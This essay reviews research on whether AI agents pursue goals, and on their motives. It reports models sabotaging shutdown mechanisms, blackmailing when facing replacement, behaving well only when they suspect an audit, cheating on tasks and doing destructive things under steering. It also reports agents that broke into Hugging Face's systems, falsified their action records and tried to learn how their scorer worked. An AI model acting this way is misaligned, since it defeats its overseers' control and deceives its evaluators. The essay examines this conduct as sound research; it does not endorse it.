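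The researchers also gave the model only the task of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding such errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks with the largest estimates. Suppose that with four blocks, a random pair is 15 centimeters high on average and the best pair is 17. If the simulated towers average 16.8 centimeters and the model's real towers average 16.2, the model's score is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) \approx 0.67$.

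Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when measuring them was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. These models are now old, so the scores matter less than the experimental design, which works on any model.

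Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its skills allowed.

The researchers checked that longer text alone didn't explain the shortfall, and according to the logs, the models nearly always had the right plan. The remaining explanation is something like unwillingness, though that word may suggest too much. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model that gives up some accuracy for speed has a second goal, rather than a weak drive to be accurate. The score also depends on the models trying hard in the single tasks. A model that was careless there too would look less skilled, and therefore more goal-directed, than it is.

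### A text grid with a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioral tests with readings of activations. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, receives a grid as text, with one symbol per square. It chooses one move at a time and has to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. In an early version that hid parts of the grid, both this model and the frontier model GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from poor ability or weak pursuit of the goal, so they showed the agent the whole grid.

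They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 percent on 7-by-7 grids to 79 percent on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100 percent on open grids to 67 percent on grids as dense as a maze. Rotating, mirroring or transposing each grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to any measure. An agent that tended to run right, as the CoinRun agent did, would have done much worse on mirrored grids. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the model has no bias, but the reported effect sizes for success and accuracy were about 0.1 or smaller.

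The researchers then blocked the agent's way with a locked door and placed a key elsewhere. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 percent went toward the key.

That 75 percent is a share of only the roughly 3 percent of moves in this grid that were not optimal. It also needs a baseline, because in an open grid about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, but the prompt may be a simpler explanation. It contains a long explanation of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the rule that the agent must have the key before it can open a door. Rerunning the doorless grid without that passage would show whether the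 model moves toward the key because of its training or because of the instructions.

In a third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, compared with about half expected from an agent with no preference, so the key seems to affect the route. The agent reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent in the same grid without a key. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance, so the key may not affect success.

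### Maps and plans in the activations

The researchers then asked whether the agent's mistakes reflect a faulty picture of the grid. They trained probes to predict what is on a square from its coordinates and the model's activations, taken just before the model starts reasoning and just after it finishes. With activations from before reasoning, a small neural-network probe got about 70 percent of squares right. Its best result was 75.7 percent, on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1 percent. The decoded maps usually include the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also put both on neighboring squares, and they often miss walls. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best guess for the agent's or the goal's position was less than two steps off on average.

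The researchers computed which moves would have been best if each decoded map had been correct. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a promising way to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals, but the figure needs a comparison. If the goal lies above and to the right in an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal, so many mistakes would count as optimal even on a map with random errors. Checking the moves against maps decoded from some other grid's activations would show how many. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9 percent of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded one. So when a move was optimal on only one of the two, it was usually the real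 grid, which suggests that the model uses finer information than the probe recovers.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right in 66.5 percent of cases using activations from after reasoning, up from 41.5 percent using activations from before. Activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, but the probe got all five right only 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1 percent of the time, but a probe could beat that just by learning which sequences of moves are common. The researchers interpret the pattern as a shift during reasoning from a broad picture of the grid toward the next action.

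Besides using probes to study what the activations encode, the researchers edited the activations in an experiment reported in an appendix. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from one run into the other at the symbols for the grid, at only the changed squares, or at the points where the probes had read. Editing any one of three layers alone never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while editing all layers at once always changed it. The move also stayed the same in 144 control edits between grids with the same best move.

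The success of the all-layer edit is weak evidence about where the model keeps its map. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid's symbols is much like replacing the grid in the prompt, and replacing them just before the action copies over a decision the model has already made. The 456 failures are more informative. They could occur because several layers carry the same information, because the information moves on before the edited layer, or because the model doesn't use the particular map the probes decode. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers. The study therefore supports the dependence claim for the goal square, but not the carrier claim for any single layer.

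### Resisting shutdown or finishing the job

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behavior, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems. Many readers took this as a sign of a drive to survive. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested that interpretation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* by editing the prompt and the environment.

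The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, runs a command to get each problem and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that running the command again will shut the machine down. The team counted the model as complying only if it ran the command on its next turn.

| Condition | Model | Complied | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 1,000 |
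| Prompt warns of shutdown and tells the model to allow it | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 1,000 |
| Prompt adds that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 1,000 |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 1,000 |
| Original prompt, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 1,000 |
| Same as the three conditions above | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 100% | 500 each |

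The model complied in 7 percent of runs. It often failed to comply by trying to submit early, save its work, or read the script, so the other 93 percent were not all sabotage. In the runs with a warning, the model's reasoning after each failure to comply mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

The run with the late shutdown is the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because a model that wanted to stay on for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. The prompt edits are harder to interpret, because the prompt that reached 100 percent both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep running the command. The team had noticed that the model sometimes stopped acting because it thought this was how to accept shutdown, which counted as a failure.

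Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, included a prompt that put allowing shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Although this is hardly ambiguous, it reduced resistance without ending it. When Google DeepMind's team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's own prompts. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Resistance varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. Models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally set the rules. Ambiguity is therefore part of the explanation, but small differences in wording affect resistance more than their meaning would suggest.

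In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply, and in 89 percent of the noncompliant runs where it had received a warning, it considered in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. This makes its resistance poor evidence of a wish to survive. Its perfect compliance when threatened with being wiped is also weak evidence that it has no such wish, because a model that doubts the threat has no reason to resist.

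Critics commenting on the post objected that staying on is useful for almost any task. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its math problems, the critics argued, is already reasoning in the way that worries them, and a stronger instruction only outweighs that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a goal the user sets and can override is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. The experiment shows that the model resisted shutdown in this environment to complete its task. The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over how reassuring that result is.

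The result may not hold in other environments. In an Anthropic experiment, most models turned to blackmail when they faced replacement, even when the replacement didn't threaten any stated goal. Removing the conflict ended the resistance in one scenario but not in the other. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

### Steering away the suspicion of a test

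A prompt that insists a scenario is real may make a model more suspicious. Developers with access to the weights can instead try to suppress the suspicion inside the network. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers evaluation awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers found that the model grew more aware of evaluations over the later stages of training. Sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", also became more active. The researchers built steering vectors from such features and from pairs of statements that a scenario was fictional or real. Steering with these vectors made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and sometimes made it misbehave more.

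The review *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector from a model raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 8 percent. The review concludes that the unedited model had behaved well in order to pass the audit.

At least two other explanations fit these numbers. The edit may have disturbed the network in a way that makes misconduct more likely, and only a comparison with random vectors of equal size can show how much of the 8 percent comes from that disturbance. Or the vector may weaken more than suspicion, because a feature that responds to AI safety topics may also help the model recognize harmful requests. Weakening it could then make the model less careful even in situations it already believed were real. An experimenter could check this by applying the same vector to realistic scenarios in which the model shows no sign of suspicion. If misconduct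 rises there too, test awareness can't be the only reason the vector increases it.

Although the 8 percent is therefore not the model's true rate of misconduct, it shows that a clean score on a behavioral audit can depend on something the audit didn't vary. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a third-party commentary, Anthropic later looked for test awareness that a newer model didn't put into words. Suppressing this awareness again increased misconduct, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 shows hints of evaluation awareness and tends to reason about how its work will be graded, but that these have only modest effects on its behavior.

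Anthropic has also steered a model with emotion vectors to test what drives it to cheat on tasks. Researchers build such vectors by contrasting a model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions. The Decoder reports that strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. With the desperate vector, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and composed. This shows that written reasoning can omit a cause of the model's behavior, but because the researchers introduced this cause themselves, it doesn't show how often that happens without steering.

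*Gemotions*, an attempt to repeat the work on an open model, found small effects. In a blackmail scenario, the unedited model blackmailed in 86 percent of runs. Adding the calm vector lowered this to 82 percent, adding the desperate vector raised it to 89 percent, and subtracting the calm vector raised it to 91 percent. All three changes are in the expected direction, but it takes about 600 runs per condition for a four-point difference to be twice its standard error, and none of the four conditions uses a random vector as a control.

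*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering with vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Anyone who had summarized the cheating results as "distress causes misconduct" would have predicted the opposite. Steering shows that a direction influences a behavior in a given scenario, but the direction's name is a poor guide to its effect in other scenarios.

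### A motive reconstructed from transcripts

Researchers sometimes have to explain an agent's behavior after the fact. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked and were less focused on stealing answers.

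Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. Using a message board they had improvised, the agents worked out within hours how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained without using the specified weakness. They searched Hugging Face for records of other runs, which the investigators interpret as an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already compute the flags, so stealing them would have gained them little, which supports this interpretation.

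The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not query the internal OpenAI model that ran about 95 percent of the agents involved. Their account of the motive is therefore based on what the agents wrote and did, not on reruns under changed conditions or on the model's activations.

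There is reason to trust the agents' written reasoning, because they discussed their cheating openly in it and showed little interest in falsifying it, though they did try to falsify the record of their actions. The investigators' interpretation of that reasoning is less reliable. There was so much text that they had to delegate most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so its summaries may be too charitable.

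The agents' motives are also hard to tell apart. The investigators report that agents joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers, and that some ran experiments for the group's benefit that risked failing their own task. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse to take that risk. But the agents who recruited volunteers looked for those with little budget left, and told one that its score was already lost. Because these volunteers had little or nothing to lose, their participation is weak evidence of what they would give up for the group.

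One episode comes closer to an experiment. An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems also hosted the programs it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in attacking Hugging Face, as one would expect if that attack was only a means of reaching the programs. Overall activity also fell on July 12, but many runs had ended at the same time, so the drop doesn't show that the other agents lost interest too.

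Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed. An experimenter could test the agents' motive by rerunning the task and telling a new group of agents this at the start. If they submit the flags and leave Hugging Face alone, the attack depended on a false belief about the scorer. If they attack anyway, they have some other motive. The investigation did not cover how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances.

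The cases differ most in what the researchers were able to change, and this limits what each can establish about a motive.

| Case | What the researchers changed | What they could conclude | What they could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block towers | The surrounding task and the encouragement | Models often use less skill than they have | Whether a competing aim, such as brevity, is the cause |
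| Text grids | The layout, the key, and activations | The agent pursues the goal square, and a useless key can draw it aside | Whether it acts on the map that the probes decode |
| Shutdown | The wording of the prompt and the timing | Resistance in this environment served the unfinished task | Whether a weak preference for survival exists beneath the instructions |
| Suspicion of a test | Activations | Good conduct in an audit can depend on directions linked to test awareness | Whether awareness itself made the difference |
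| Hugging Face | Nothing | Which reasons the agents gave, and that their actions mostly fit them | Whether they would have attacked with a correct belief about the scorer |
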